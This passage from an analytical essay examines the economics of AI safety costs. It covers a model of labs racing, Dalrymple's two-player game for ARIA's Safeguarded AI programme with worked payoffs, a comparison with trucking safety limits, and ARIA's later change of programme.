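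The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger it adds and gains a better chance at the prize with every month it saves. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as the labs would require if they decided together. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Similarly, some truckers drove faster when electronic logs enforced limits on their hours.

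Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed. In the model, it could reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from another group's worked example and sets the value of a lead so that the labs choose the assumed speed. With a starting figure of 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The conclusion that one lab's restraint achieves less than a common rule seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

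### ARIA's two-player game

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggested that companies might give up most of AI's potential value for safety. Its central idea was a gatekeeper, an AI system that uses mathematical models and proofs to keep other AI systems within agreed limits. Dalrymple argued that developers might agree to use only such safe designs if the restriction ended within 15 years and the designs earned more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

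The argument rests on a game between two players, who each choose a safe or a mainstream design. Winning the race with a mainstream design is worth 1 and losing to one is worth 0.1. If there is an accident, both players get nothing. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of an accident with a mainstream design and 0.6% with a safe one. A safe player facing a mainstream one wins 5% of the time.

Safe designs earn a fraction f of the full value for T years. After that, the world is safe enough for unconstrained AI, and players earn the full value. With money discounted at 5.33% a year, the overall share of value that safe designs keep is

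f × (1 − d) + d, where d = (1/1.0533)^T

In Dalrymple's main example, T is 10 years and f is 16.9%. Then d is 0.595 and the overall share is about 66%. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose mainstream, an accident wipes out half the value. Each has an equal chance of a payoff of 1 or 0.1 before that loss, so each gets 0.28 on average. If both choose safe, each gets 0.66 and neither gains by switching, so the game is a stag hunt. A player would need to be at least 57% confident that the other will choose safe for safe to be the better choice.

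The same formulas can check the 5% figure. Cooperation is stable when safe designs keep at least about 50.5% of the value over all years. If f is 5%, they keep that much for waits of up to about 14 years, slightly less than the 15-year limit Dalrymple gives. For waits of 13 years or less, cooperation is stable even if safe designs earn nothing in the meantime, because so much of the value comes later.

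An accessible version of the plan describes Dalrymple's chart differently. In that version, Dalrymple puts the expected result of a successful programme at 20% instead of 16.9%, and says that stable cooperation needs a share of at least 50%, which would rule out the 20% result. The 5% in the original plan refers only to the years of waiting, while the 50% is close to the 50.5% threshold for the value over all years, so the description probably confuses the two shares.

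### Why 5% can be enough for AI and 99% too little for trucking

If the carrier in the first table gives up 1% of its revenue, it loses nearly all of its profit and keeps only about 1% of what it had. That is an even larger sacrifice than a developer makes by keeping 5% of its potential profit. The developer seems far more tolerant than a carrier that can't give up 1% of its revenue because the developer's loss is measured against profit and the carrier's against revenue.

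The developer can gain from that sacrifice, because a mainstream accident would destroy its own business along with its rival's. In Dalrymple's main example, cooperation stops being stable if the chance of a mainstream accident is below about 34%. If mainstream designs were no riskier than safe ones, cooperation wouldn't be stable no matter how much safe designs earned. By contrast, when one carrier's truck crashes, the other carriers stay in business and may even gain that carrier's customers.

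The developer's sacrifice also ends, while the carrier's loss recurs every year with no larger income to follow. If the players in the main example discounted the future at 10% a year instead of 5.33%, safe designs would keep only 49% of the value, and cooperation would no longer be stable. A carrier with interest to pay and a few months of cash couldn't wait ten years even for a certain reward.

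The 5% also depends on both players choosing safe designs. A player that chooses a safe design alone gets 0.08, but would get 0.28 by joining the race. The carrier in the test also limits itself alone, and would lose nothing if the limit bound every carrier. So in both industries, firms can sometimes afford restraint that one firm couldn't afford alone, provided they all adopt it.

The game's tolerance for a large safety tax depends on its assumptions. Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk to represent maximum uncertainty, not as an estimate. The game has only two players, and each makes a single choice. A third developer that doubts the danger could make cooperation much harder, and so could investors who want their money back within five years.

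### ARIA changes its programme

ARIA has since moved away from this plan. Dalrymple had intended to fund a team to train AI systems with provable safety, partly to answer the objection that such systems wouldn't be economically competitive. The team was to build a controller that performed better in simulation than uncertified alternatives. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled this part because AI was advancing faster than expected and many of the abilities it needed would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

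That was a reasonable way to save money, but it removed the programme's most direct test of how large the safety tax would be.

In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann's statement bears on the 57% confidence that each player in the game would need, though it is one director's judgement and doesn't refute the game. A developer that doubts its rivals will cooperate does better in the game by choosing the mainstream design.

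Ammann hopes that organisations will use AI that has been proven safe to balance power grids and manage supply chains, with benefits that could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. That plan relies on buyers insisting on guarantees, not on developers reaching an agreement. It is more likely to work with grid operators than with freight customers. A carrier could adopt a certified planner that easily outperforms its present dispatchers and still lose business to a rival whose planner has no limits.
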